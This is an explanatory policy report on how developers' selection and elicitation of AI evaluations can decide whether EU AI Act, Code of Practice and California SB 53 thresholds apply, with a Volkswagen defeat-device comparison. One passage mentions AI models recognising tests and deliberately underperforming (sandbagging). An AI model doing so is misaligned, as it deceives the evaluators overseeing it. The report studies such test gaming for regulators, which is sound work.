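# How AI developers' choice of evaluations can decide whether regulatory thresholds apply

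## How a test result can switch obligations on or off

Some AI rules, and some of the safety commitments that AI companies publish, apply only to models that have reached a certain level. The company that built the model often chooses the tests, runs them and reports the result. It takes on duties such as tighter security, reports to an authority or extra safeguards before release only if the result is above that level. Developers may therefore have a reason to choose tests with the result in mind, and anyone who writes or enforces such rules needs to know how much the choice of tests can affect the outcome.

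### Evaluations, suites and elicitation

An AI model is the trained program underneath a product such as a chatbot, and an evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. It may consist of exam questions in virology, a mock computer network for the model to break into, or a programming job that would take a person an afternoon. A benchmark is an evaluation with fixed tasks and scoring, so that people can compare models. One test rarely settles whether a model is dangerous, so developers tend to run several. An evaluation suite is the set of evaluations whose results they use together to make one decision.

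*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) draws on a philosophical account in which having a capability means that a system would reliably succeed at something if it "tried". The paper separates competence, which is having the capability, from performance, which is showing it successfully. A regulator wants to know whether a model is competent, but a test shows only how it performed on that occasion.

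Elicitation means getting a model to show its best performance through better prompts, tools, further training and repeated attempts. Suppose a model solves a certain hacking task in one attempt out of ten. A tester who allows a single attempt will most likely record a failure, while one who allows ten and can recognise a success has about a 65% chance of recording at least one (1 − 0.9¹⁰, if the attempts are independent). A low score can therefore mean that the model lacks an ability or that the testers did too little to elicit it, and a reader can't tell which from the score alone.

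### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

A threshold is the level of a measured quantity at which a duty begins to apply, and crossing it is called triggering the duty. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) define a threshold as a simple decision rule in which regulators compare a quantity with a fixed value and give more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. For example, the Federal Reserve supervises American banks more closely if they have $250 billion or more in assets.

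*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares compute, capability and risk as possible quantities for setting AI thresholds.

A compute threshold is a number of arithmetic operations used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The best-known threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, above which the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Developers can estimate how much compute a model will use before training begins, so they know early whether a rule will cover them. Compute is a proxy for capability, because larger training runs have tended to produce more capable models, and capability is in turn a proxy for risk.

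A capability threshold is a specified ability, such as providing instructions for acquiring a biological weapon, that triggers safety measures if a model has it. Capability is a better guide to danger than compute, but an imperfect one, because the damage also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, what means they have, and how well society has prepared. Determining whether a model has crossed the threshold requires an evaluation, which cannot be done until the model exists.

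A risk threshold defines how much harm, at what likelihood, is too much. Koessler and colleagues suggest a threshold under which the likelihood that cybercriminals use an AI system to cause X amount of damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points. Other industries use specific numbers. In US aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. There is little accident data on AI to support a figure like that, so estimates have to draw mostly on modelling and expert judgement.

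For this reason, Koessler and colleagues would use risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds. A company or regulator first decides how much risk is tolerable, then maps the paths from a capability to harm and looks for the level of capability at which the estimated risk would exceed that limit. That level becomes the capability threshold, which triggers safety measures day to day. Compute serves as an initial filter for deciding which models to examine.

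Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all define capability thresholds in their safety frameworks, which also state what the developer will do when a model crosses them. But regulators have used training compute as a proxy, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes the use of thresholds to trigger duties as broadly established in the regulatory practice of advanced economies, and likewise treats compute as a pre-screen.

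Developers have more room to influence some of these quantities than others. Fairly authoritative methods exist for counting compute. The result of a capability evaluation depends on the choice of tasks and the effort put into elicitation. Risk estimates leave even more room, and Koessler and colleagues warn that companies can use the uncertainty and subjectivity of these estimates to produce the results they want, "with an added veneer of plausibility". However, compute may be harder for outsiders to check. Bommasani and colleagues point out that outsiders may be able to reproduce a risk evaluation, but may need to monitor the developer's computing resources to verify training compute.

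### Why a sharp line makes a small difference valuable

Most risks vary continuously, but a threshold sorts every case into one of two groups. Suppose a developer's duties begin when its model scores 60 on an evaluation suite. Models that score 59 and 61 are about equally dangerous, but only the developer of the model that scores 61 has those duties. The same two-point difference between 70 and 72 would not change either developer's duties.

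Economists call a jump of this kind a notch. *Buenas notches* (Slemrod, 2013), a review of notches in tax policy, defines one as a point where an incremental change in behaviour causes a discrete change in what a person owes. Its example is an American tax credit for retirement savings. A married couple with an income of $30,000 could claim 50% of up to $2,000 in deposits, but a couple with $30,001 could claim only 20%, so one extra dollar of income could cost them $600. The alternative is a kink, where the rate changes at the line but the total does not jump. The US government once offered first-time home buyers an $8,000 credit that vanished above an income limit. When it extended the scheme in 2010, it replaced this notch with kinks by phasing the credit out gradually.

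Kleven (2016), in *Bunching*, observes that notches and kinks both create incentives to bunch, or cluster in unusual numbers just on the favourable side of a threshold. The World Bank's *Ready, Set, Bunch!* gives the example of firms that report earnings just below the point where taxes or costly regulations begin.

Slemrod distinguishes two types of notch, and the distinction fits AI rather well. Some notches depend on an amount, such as income or floor space, and a compute threshold is of this type. Others depend on how officials classify something, which they do by testing several characteristics and then assigning it to one category or another. When Chile taxed cars much more heavily than panel trucks, a panel truck soon appeared on the market with glass windows in place of panels and upholstered seats in the back. A capability threshold is more like the second type, because "dangerous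 in biology" has no natural unit and somebody has to decide which tests represent it.

### When a lower result pays

The economics of law enforcement offers a way to quantify the incentive. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that a person commits an offence if the expected benefit exceeds what he could get by using his time and resources in other ways. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, begin with the simplest case, in which the authorities catch every offender and a person commits a harmful act only if the gain exceeds the fine. The gain can be the money a firm saves by not taking a precaution, such as buying pollution-control equipment. For an AI developer, it would be the money saved when regulatory duties never take effect.

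Detection is seldom certain, so the fine has to count in proportion to its probability. Let C be the cost of the duties, g the cost of arranging a lower result, q the chance of detection and F the penalty. A developer who accepts an unfavourable result pays C. A developer who arranges a lower one pays g in any case, and F with probability q. The arrangement is cheaper on average when

C > g + qF

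In an invented example where the duties cost €20 million, the arrangement costs €1 million and the penalty is €60 million, the arrangement saves money on average if 20 > 1 + 60q, where q is the chance of detection. This is true when q is below 19/60, or about 32%. At a 10% chance of detection, the arrangement costs €7 million on average, which is less than the duties. At 50%, it costs €31 million, which is more. This assumes that a developer who pays the penalty escapes the duties. If the authority imposes them as well, detection costs the developer €80 million, and the break-even point falls to 19/80, or about 24%.

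In theory, a regulator can offset weak detection with a larger fine. With q at 10%, any penalty above €190 million would remove the gain. Becker reports a common view among people with judicial experience that changing the probability of conviction affects the number of offences more than changing the punishment. The formula cannot reflect that difference because it multiplies q by F, so doubling either has the same effect.

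The effort needed to get a model under the threshold also depends on how far above it the model scores. If the threshold is 60 and the model scores 61, choosing slightly different tasks may be enough. A developer whose model scores 90 might need a different test suite altogether, or might have to fabricate results. Complying with the duties costs the same in both cases, so the temptation to avoid them should be strongest when a model scores just above the threshold.

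Some arrangements don't break the law. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) describes two pressures on firms under the EU AI Act. The cost of compliance gives them a reason to get around the duties, while heavy penalties give them a reason to comply with the letter of the law. The paper uses the word "avoision" for conduct that responds to both pressures by defeating a law's purpose without breaking it. A developer who finds a lawful way to get a lower score faces no penalty, so F drops out and the condition becomes C > g. In the example, C is 20 and g is 1.

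This calculation leaves out much that matters to a company. A developer may lose customers and official goodwill if the arrangement comes to light, and may face liability if the model later does harm. The people involved have consciences, and staff who object may refuse to take part or may tell the authority, which raises q. Polinsky and Shavell treat several such complications as extensions of the basic theory, including social norms, repeat offenders, and imperfect knowledge of how likely and how large the sanctions are. The calculation also ignores whatever a developer might gain from a high score. It can show only whether a lower result is better financially, and a company may well decide otherwise.

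### The argument for late thresholds

From these pieces one can build a general argument against relying on developers' tests:

1. Developers gain if a model stays below the threshold.
2. Developers choose the tests that decide whether it does.
3. That choice can move the result across the threshold.
4. The authority cannot see this, or cannot correct it.

Therefore thresholds based on developers' own tests take effect too late.

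Yew and colleagues proposed a version of the first three steps. Results from benchmarks and other technical tools can place a general-purpose model in the AI Act's systemic-risk class, which carries additional duties. Developers may therefore "benchmark shop" by evaluating selectively so that the results do not show high-impact capabilities. Yew and colleagues offered this as a hypothesis about a young law and wrote that avoision under it had so far been little documented.

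*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) points out that regulators who rely on benchmark scores implicitly assume the scores are informative about a model's underlying capabilities. If a developer has designed the benchmark suite strategically, the model's capabilities and risks may differ from those the score implies. Bommasani and colleagues raise a related worry about rules that let firms judge for themselves whether they are covered. They cite an earlier AI policy in New York and warn that such rules may fail to have their intended effect because of widespread "null compliance".

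The conclusion depends on all four steps. For example, if the authority could repeat the tests with its own tasks and elicitation methods, a developer's choice of favourable tests would have much less effect, even if the other three steps held.

Tests that understate a model's ability can make duties begin too late. Suppose a developer releases four models in succession, with true abilities of 55, 65, 75 and 85 on some scale, and duties should begin above 60. An accurate test triggers them at the second model. If the developer's choice of tests lowers every result by 12 points, the scores are 43, 53, 63 and 73, and the duties begin at the third model. The second model is then released without the safeguards that the threshold was meant to trigger.

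## Which AI rules depend on evaluation results

As of late 2026, most AI laws with thresholds use training compute to decide which developers they cover. Test results matter at other points, such as when a developer disputes that it is covered or works out which safeguards its model needs. The main rules are the EU AI Act, a voluntary Code of Practice that developers can follow to comply with the Act, and state laws in California, New York and Illinois. The table leaves out the New York and Illinois laws, which resemble California's.

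| Rule | What counts | Who measures it | Who sets the threshold | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, presumption | Training compute | The developer | EU legislators, at 10²⁵ FLOP; the Commission can change it | Notice to the Commission and heavier duties |
| EU AI Act, rebuttal | Capabilities compared with the most advanced models | The developer submits evidence and the Commission assesses it | Nobody fixes a level; it moves with the best models | Release from the heavier duties if the Commission agrees |
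| EU AI Act, designation | Capabilities or impact | The Commission | The Commission, using criteria in Annex XIII | Heavier duties |
| Code of Practice, risk tiers | Mainly capabilities | The developer, usually with outside evaluators | The developer | A decision on whether the risk is acceptable |
| California's SB 53, coverage | Training compute and revenue | The developer | State legislators, at 10²⁶ operations and $500 million a year | A duty to publish and follow a safety framework |
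| California's SB 53, published frameworks | Catastrophic risk | The developer | The developer | The safeguards that the developer has promised |

### How a model enters the EU's systemic-risk class

The AI Act places its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on providers of models with systemic risk. These providers must evaluate their models, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The provider is the company that puts the model on the EU market under its own name, usually the developer.

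Under Article 51, a model belongs to this class if it has "high impact capabilities", which can be assessed with tools that include "indicators and benchmarks". Test results can therefore affect whether a model qualifies. But the article also presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and so far most classifications have rested on this presumption.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission applies these provisions. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting a requirement that leads to the presumption, or of learning that its model will meet one. The Commission currently recognises only two such requirements, both based on compute. One is the 10²⁵ threshold. The other applies to companies that modify another company's high-impact model,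 and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) puts it at one-third of the compute used to train the original model. On the Commission's reading, a high benchmark score does not oblige a provider to notify.

The Commission expects developers to estimate total compute before they start the main training run. If the estimate exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, they should notify at that point, reporting the figure to two significant digits and describing how they arrived at it. A developer may therefore have to notify months before it has a finished model to evaluate.

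The rules are less clear for models trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP. Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and it matches the best models in the world. Under Article 51 the model has high-impact capabilities, and the Commission considers that the heavier duties apply as soon as a model meets that condition. But the model is below the compute threshold, so on the Commission's reading the developer doesn't have to notify the Commission. If the developer never runs demanding tests, it may have no result showing that the duties apply.

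A court could read the law more strictly. The official text on the European Commission's *Article 52* page requires notification whenever a model meets the high-impact condition, and that sentence does not mention compute. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII lists the criteria, which include the model's size, its training data and compute, its results on benchmarks and evaluations, and the number of business users it reaches. This route exists partly because compute alone doesn't identify every capable model. In a 2025 comment published by the law firm Pinsent Masons, an official pointed out that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had reached frontier capabilities with less compute,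 and that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, could designate models based on capabilities.

### Whether the Commission has changed the threshold

The Commission can amend the threshold, or add benchmarks to it, through a delegated act, which changes or supplements details of an EU law without a new vote on the whole law. MLex, a regulatory news service, reported in 2025 that France and Germany wanted a higher compute threshold to ease the burden on local firms. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had still not committed to an update by April 2026, although tens of models looked likely to pass 10²⁵ FLOP within months.

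An official benchmark test for systemic risk seems further away than a new compute threshold. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note in which the Commission made a review of the compute threshold a priority for the year and de-prioritised work on the criteria for systemic risk. In November 2026, the European Commission's *Article 51* page still gave 10²⁵ FLOP and listed no benchmarks. As of December 2026, there was no sign that the Commission had designated a model, ruled on a rebuttal or published the list of systemic-risk models that Article 52 requires. Designations and rulings can involve trade secrets, so the Commission may have made some without announcing them.

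### Contesting the presumption

Test results have their clearest role in EU law when a provider whose model crosses 10²⁵ FLOP argues that the model does not belong in the systemic-risk class. Under Article 52, the provider may send its arguments with the notification, and it bears the burden of showing that its model is an exception.

A provider succeeds mainly by showing that the model does not, or will not, have high-impact capabilities. The European Commission expects the provider to report what it knows about the model's capabilities, including actual or forecast benchmark results. A provider that has not finished training could use a scaling analysis, which uses the scores of smaller models to estimate how a larger one will perform. The Commission also strongly advises providers to describe the model's architecture, size, training data and expected use of tools. But it does not prescribe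 any particular benchmark, number of attempts or standard of elicitation, so the provider chooses these itself.

Suppose a company has results from eight benchmarks. Its model trails the leading models by 20 points on five and matches them on the other three, which all concern biology. If the company submits only the first five results, its model appears much less capable than the leading models. If it submits all eight, the Commission may decide that the presumption should stand.

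The Commission has limited what a provider can gain this way. It will consider how far the training compute exceeds the threshold, so a model at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP should be harder to exempt than one at 1.1 × 10²⁵. It will also look at evidence of capability other than the benchmarks, and it will accept a rebuttal only if the arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The heavier duties continue to apply while it decides.

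The Commission also does not let a provider leave the class by arguing that safeguards, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests, make a capable model harmless. Its reason is that the model still poses a risk that somebody has to keep assessing and controlling. The filter can count later as part of the provider's effort to reduce that risk. By the same logic, a low score should not help a provider if the model scored low only because the filter blocked the test questions, though the Commission has not spelled this out.

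Even after an acceptance, the provider has to notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, or if it emerges that the decision rested on "substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading information". The Commission may then reverse its decision. The company in the example above that left out its biology results would risk such a reversal. A forecast carries a similar risk, since the finished model may turn out much more capable than the provider predicted. In the previous section's cost calculation, a developer who misleads the Commission could therefore end up paying both the penalty and the cost of the duties.

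Under a separate procedure, providers of designated models can ask the Commission for reassessment six months after the designation, but only with objective, detailed reasons that have arisen since. They may submit new test results to support the request. If the Commission keeps the designation, they have to wait at least another six months before asking again.

### Comparison with the most advanced models

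Under the Act, a model has high-impact capabilities if it is at least as capable as the most advanced models. The European Commission expects this level to change as capabilities increase and risks evolve. Whether a model meets the definition may therefore depend as much on which models its provider compares it with as on its own score.

Suppose a model scores 70 on a suite where the three leading models score 74, 72 and 71. Its developer would struggle to argue that it is not among the most advanced models. A year later the three leaders score 92, 90 and 88, and another company notifies the Commission of a model that also scores 70. This company has a much better argument for an exemption, even though its model can do everything the first one could. If a score of 70 meant that a model could help a novice make a dangerous pathogen, it would still mean that a year later.

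The guidelines do not specify how many models count as "most advanced". A provider whose model ranks sixth might compare it with the single best model, while the Commission might compare it with the top ten. The guidelines also do not specify whether a model has to match the leaders overall or in only one field. This matters for specialised risks, because a model with a mediocre average score may be as good as any at finding software vulnerabilities.

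Even with the right models, the comparison can mislead if the testing conditions differ. If a leading developer published a score that its model reached with good tools and many attempts, a provider that gives its own model one attempt and no tools will overestimate the gap between the two models.

A practical advantage of the relative standard is that it lets developers use capability comparisons to avoid the heavier duties without a change to the law. If tens of models pass 10²⁵ FLOP, many may be far from the frontier, and legislators probably did not intend the duties for their developers. But rebuttals would then stop being exceptional, and the Commission would have to judge many more sets of benchmark results chosen by the companies themselves.

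Some legal scholars object to the standard itself. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, see no clear reason why large-scale manipulation or discrimination should count as systemic only when it comes from the most advanced models. Less capable systems can also cause widespread harm, especially if they are deeply embedded in critical infrastructure. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that systemic risk in the Act works less as a concrete threshold than as a flexible legal category that preserves the uncertainty about these models. Both a provider making a rebuttal and the Commission rejecting one could use that flexibility.

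### Enforcement, fines and the Commission's own tests

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The higher amount is the maximum, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. A provider that fails to notify the Commission when required can face both a fine and a designation.

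The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mätzler (2026), in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that providers of systemic-risk models had to answer extra questions about their additional duties. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* notes that independent external evaluation was one of the subjects. Each request must include a warning that the provider may be fined for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. A provider could therefore commit an offence by sending the Commission a misleading selection of test results in reply.

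If documents are not enough, the Commission can evaluate a model itself under Article 92, with the help of independent experts. Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* summarises the procedural rules, which took effect on 10 August 2026 and include how providers must give access to a model. The fourth step of the argument for late thresholds depends on the authority being unable to see or correct a developer's choice of tests. In the EU, the authority now has the legal power to do both, but whether it can in practice depends on its staff, its tests and how often it uses that power.

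Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers models that a developer keeps to itself. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they go on the market. A Chinese legal commentary, 虎嗅网's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), treats this as a structural gap, because a model can cause serious harm during internal testing. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that an unreleased model is out of scope. The guidelines repeat the exclusion, but under them a model's lifecycle starts at the beginning of its main training run, and developers are expected to give notification before training is complete.

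### The Code of Practice

Independent experts appointed by the Commission drafted the Code of Practice. Its Safety and Security chapter describes one way to meet the duties for systemic-risk models. Signing is voluntary, but companies that do not sign have to show in some other way that they comply and can expect more scrutiny from the AI Office.

Developers have much more influence over thresholds under this chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) than under the Act. A company that signs the chapter defines its own risk tiers, which are levels of capability that it associates with increasing risk. It then evaluates its model, works out which tier the model has reached and decides whether the risk is acceptable. A template by METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, draws mainly on the Code and has parts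 on deciding whether to accept a risk and on estimating when future models will reach higher tiers.

For example, a developer might define its second tier for cyberattacks as the ability to break into a well-defended company network without human help. If the model can't do this in testing, it stays in the first tier, and the developer may conclude that its existing safeguards are enough. The tests therefore affect what the developer has to do to comply with the AI Act, though not whether the Act applies to the model.

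The Code also sets lighter requirements for some models that resemble models already assessed under it. Signatories normally have to use independent external evaluators. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page on Kris Yotam's wiki describes two exceptions, one for companies that cannot find a qualified evaluator and one for models that are "similarly safe" to a model already shown to comply with the Code. A company establishes this similarity by comparing the models' benchmark performance and other characteristics, such as architecture. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, a company can also be exempt from publishing summaries of its safety framework and model report if its model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer".

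This gives developers a reason to choose benchmarks on which a new model looks like its predecessor. Suppose a company's new model is no better than the old one at school-level science but much better at planning laboratory work. The company could claim the exemption if it compared the models only on science exams, where they would score similarly. If the comparison included laboratory planning, it would show a large difference, and an outside evaluator would have to test the new model.

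Such a comparison requires details of both models, which usually only the developer has, so companies tend to compare two of their own products. The AI Office can question the result only if it notices the problem. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, argues that providers still partly define the criteria that the AI Office enforces. Providers decide when an evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing. These decisions shape a model's safety profile, but providers do not have to disclose them as decisions. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without requiring companies to choose in a particular way.

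### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, after vetoing a stricter bill the year before, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The act implements recommendations from the California report by Bommasani and colleagues, and an analysis for the California State Assembly called its approach very light-touch.

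SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and 虎嗅网 notes that later rounds of training count towards the total. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have additional duties. Neither threshold depends on what the model can do, so a developer cannot avoid the law by choosing easier tests.

Once a developer is covered, evaluations affect what it has to do. Large developers must write, implement and publish a safety framework, according to the legislative digest on CalMatters. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* lists risk thresholds, mitigations and third-party assessments among the subjects a framework must describe. Before releasing a model, a large developer must also publish a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risk. But the state does not set the risk thresholds or choose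 the tests. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes the law as aiming for more transparency about how developers define and assess the thresholds.

Large developers are legally required to follow the frameworks they publish. A framework might commit a company to tighter security once a model can substantially help someone make a biological weapon. If the company finds that its model can do this, it has to tighten security or face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If its tests suggest that the model cannot, the commitment does not take effect. The company writes the threshold, runs the tests, and can revise the framework later, so it largely determines the content of the legal duty that the state enforces.

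*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) defends this arrangement on the grounds that AI companies hold much of the relevant expertise and that legislators who write detailed rules too early may entrench poor ones. SB 53 therefore leaves companies to design their own practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and gives public bodies a role in checking their claims. On this view, the law is partly a way to gather evidence for later policy. But a company that chooses its tests also shapes that evidence, so the approach depends on checks that can reveal weak tests.

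Singer, Bateman and colleagues write that California's SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act does not take effect until 1 January 2027, so in late 2026 it does not yet give developers a reason to want a lower score. Illinois' SB 315 goes further than SB 53 in some respects. According to 虎嗅网, it names both development and deployment as triggers, but its main disclosure duties still begin at deployment, and it relies on risk assessments of internal use and annual third-party audits to cover earlier stages.

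Outside these laws, a company can choose how far to follow its safety framework, except where its contracts or its claims to customers and investors bind it.

### Where the choice of tests has legal effect

A developer cannot use evaluations to stay below the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold or California's 10²⁶ threshold, because both count compute. This limits the "benchmark shopping" that worried Yew and colleagues. Under the current EU guidelines, a model above 10²⁵ FLOP enters the systemic-risk class whatever its scores. Favourable benchmark results can only help the developer get it removed, and the developer must persuade an authority that can ask for more information, run its own tests and reverse its decision.

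A developer's choice of evaluations can still decide whether the heavier duties apply to a capable model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer has no compute figure to report, so unless the Commission learns of the model's abilities in some other way, the developer's tests may be the only evidence that those duties apply.

A developer's choice of evaluations probably has the greatest effect after a law covers that developer. Under the Code of Practice, a company's tests influence which risk tier a model falls into and whether outside evaluators examine it. Under SB 53, they influence which of its own promises the company must keep. Regulators review few of these decisions in advance, and the company does not have to meet a separate burden of proof, as it would in a rebuttal.

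A delegated act could give tests a larger role in deciding which models enter the EU class. Under the recital reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, benchmarks should supplement the compute threshold and be "strong predictors" of capability and risk. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) suggested a method to the Commission's research service in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*. If the Commission adopted a benchmark threshold and left developers to run the tests, a low score could keep a model out of the class from the start, so the developer would not need to win a rebuttal.

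## What counts as strategic choice of evaluations

Strategic choice of evaluations means choosing or designing tests because of how their results will affect whether a model crosses a threshold. A company does this if it tests its model on school-level chemistry because it expects harder tasks to put the model over the threshold. A company that picks the same questions because it can't afford better ones is not choosing strategically, even if both companies report the same score.

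The definition covers everything a developer decides about a test, including the tasks, the tools, the number of attempts, the pass mark and the evaluator. It includes choices meant to push a model over a threshold or to keep it under. A choice can count even if it fails or is lawful.

### What the definition leaves out

A developer might retrain a model so that it can no longer plan a cyberattack, purely to avoid the duties that come with that ability. The model then scores lower because it has actually lost the ability. Whatever the developer's motive, the model is less dangerous, which is presumably what the people who wrote the rule wanted.

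The definition also excludes honest error, though this is much harder to distinguish from strategic choice. Good evaluations are expensive and the science is young, so a team may under-elicit a model because nobody has yet worked out how to get its best performance. Such errors tend to produce the low scores that developers have an interest in, because weak prompts, missing tools and too few attempts can easily lower a score but seldom raise it. Honest but hurried testers would therefore report scores that were too low overall, so low scores alone are not proof that anyone was being strategic.

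A model may also recognise a test and deliberately underperform on its own initiative. O'Brien calls this sandbagging in *Evaluation Awareness*.

Falsification means reporting a result that the test did not produce, or building a product that behaves differently under test. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen et al., 2025) lists several products designed to deceive. Some smartphones run software that boosts their performance during common benchmarks. HP printers accepted other companies' ink cartridges during testing, then rejected them months later after a firmware update. Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known example on the list.

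### Volkswagen's defeat device

In 2006, Volkswagen engineers began designing a diesel engine to meet stricter American limits on nitrogen oxides (NOx), a group of gases that harm human health. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, those involved realised they could not meet the limits with an engine that enough customers would want, and decided to use software to cheat the emissions test.

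In the official test, the car ran through a published sequence of speeds on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays in place. Volkswagen's software recognised the sequence and switched the car into a mode that met the limits. On the road, the software substantially reduced the emission controls, and the car emitted up to 40 times as much NOx as US standards allowed. Software or hardware that does this is called a defeat device.

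Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016. Around 2012, parts began to fail in some of them, and engineers suspected that the cars were spending too long in test mode. According to prosecutors, the engineers improved the software in 2014 so that cars started in road mode and switched to test mode only when they detected a test. They also had the software monitor the steering wheel angle to help it detect the dynamometer. Volkswagen installed the new version in existing cars through an update that it presented to regulators and customers as a repair.

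In March 2014, researchers at West Virginia University published measurements showing that some Volkswagen cars emitted far more NOx on the road than in the official tests. California's air regulator, working with the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), then asked the company increasingly specific questions and tested cars itself. The prosecutors allege that for more than 18 months employees blamed the difference on innocent technical faults. The EPA issued a formal notice of violation on 18 September 2015, according to its page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. Volkswagen admitted to the device that month.

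Volkswagen pleaded guilty in March 2017, according to the Los Angeles Times (2017). It paid a criminal fine of $2.8 billion and $1.5 billion in civil penalties, on top of earlier American settlements of $14.7 billion and $1 billion. The software was in 11 million vehicles worldwide. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Bilprodusenter vant første runde i stor diesel-rettssak*, a Norwegian news report from July 2026, says that Volkswagen has paid more than €32 billion in total in fines and compensation.

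### Why a lenient test is different

A developer that chooses an easy test and describes it accurately has reported something true. If a company states that its model scored 40% on a set of undergraduate biology questions, with one attempt at each, a reader who knows the field can see how little that rules out. Readers of Volkswagen's emissions results could not make the same allowance. The test was the official one and the published procedure was accurate, but the cars emitted less during the test than they did on the road.

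The remedies also differ. A regulator that finds a test too lenient can ask for a harder one. A stricter limit on the same test may do nothing against a defeat device, because the car can still recognise the test. Only measurements on the road revealed the problem.

Volkswagen also broke an explicit ban and lied to the authorities. A developer that is free to choose its own test does neither by choosing an easy one, but it comes close to falsification if it describes the easy test as thorough or hides the conditions that made it easy. The result may be just as bad for people outside the company, since a dangerous model released without safeguards does the same damage whether its developer lied about a test or lawfully picked a weak one.

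### Intent and effect in an English court

Volkswagen's software was an easy case because it was designed to cheat the test and made the air dirtier. A London trial over other manufacturers' diesel cars had to deal with devices that had one of these features without the other. In *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and Others*, Cockerill (2026) decided the main legal issues in claims by about 1.6 million car owners, none of whom alleged that their cars contained the Volkswagen device.

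The EU emissions regulation at issue refers to both purpose and effect. It defines a defeat device as a part of the design that senses something such as temperature or engine speed "for the purpose of" changing how the emission controls work, and that makes those controls less effective in normal driving. The owners emphasised the effect, arguing that the controls should work on the road more or less as they do in the test, with narrow exceptions. Mercedes argued that the ban covers only devices that recognise the test.

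Cockerill largely agreed with the manufacturers. On her reading, a defeat device has to sense the test, or conditions close to it, and operate in order to make the controls work better there than on the road. It was not enough for the owners to show that the controls worked less well outside the test, according to the High Court's summary of the ruling, *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026).

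The choice of criterion made a large difference. On Cockerill's reading, only three of the 20 sample vehicles contained a defeat device. She also recorded what she would have found on a broader reading. The owners counted 12 vehicles on that basis, according to Constable (2026) in *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and Others*, a later ruling in the same litigation.

A device could be shown to meet either the purpose criterion or the effect criterion without being shown to meet the other. A Mercedes device held the engine coolant at 70°C instead of letting it warm to about 95°C. For engine starts between 20°C and 30°C, the range used in the official test, it ran on a timer of 1,300 to 1,600 seconds, which was longer than the 1,180-second test. Cockerill found that this was a defeat device, although the evidence did not establish that it made the emission controls less effective on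 the road. Renault had programmed some cars to reduce one of their NOx controls when the engine was working hard. The evidence established that this made the controls less effective, but Cockerill did not find that the device was designed to recognise the test.

Cockerill did not require an admission to find that a device had a prohibited purpose. For the Mercedes device, Constable reports that she relied on how it operated, the limited documents, the German regulator's findings and the lack of a credible explanation from the company's expert. She also held that a fuel-injection mode in some Peugeot and Citroën cars was a defeat device, even though it mainly served to reduce noise and soot. The mode ran for only one second in a road test and gave its best results in the official test.

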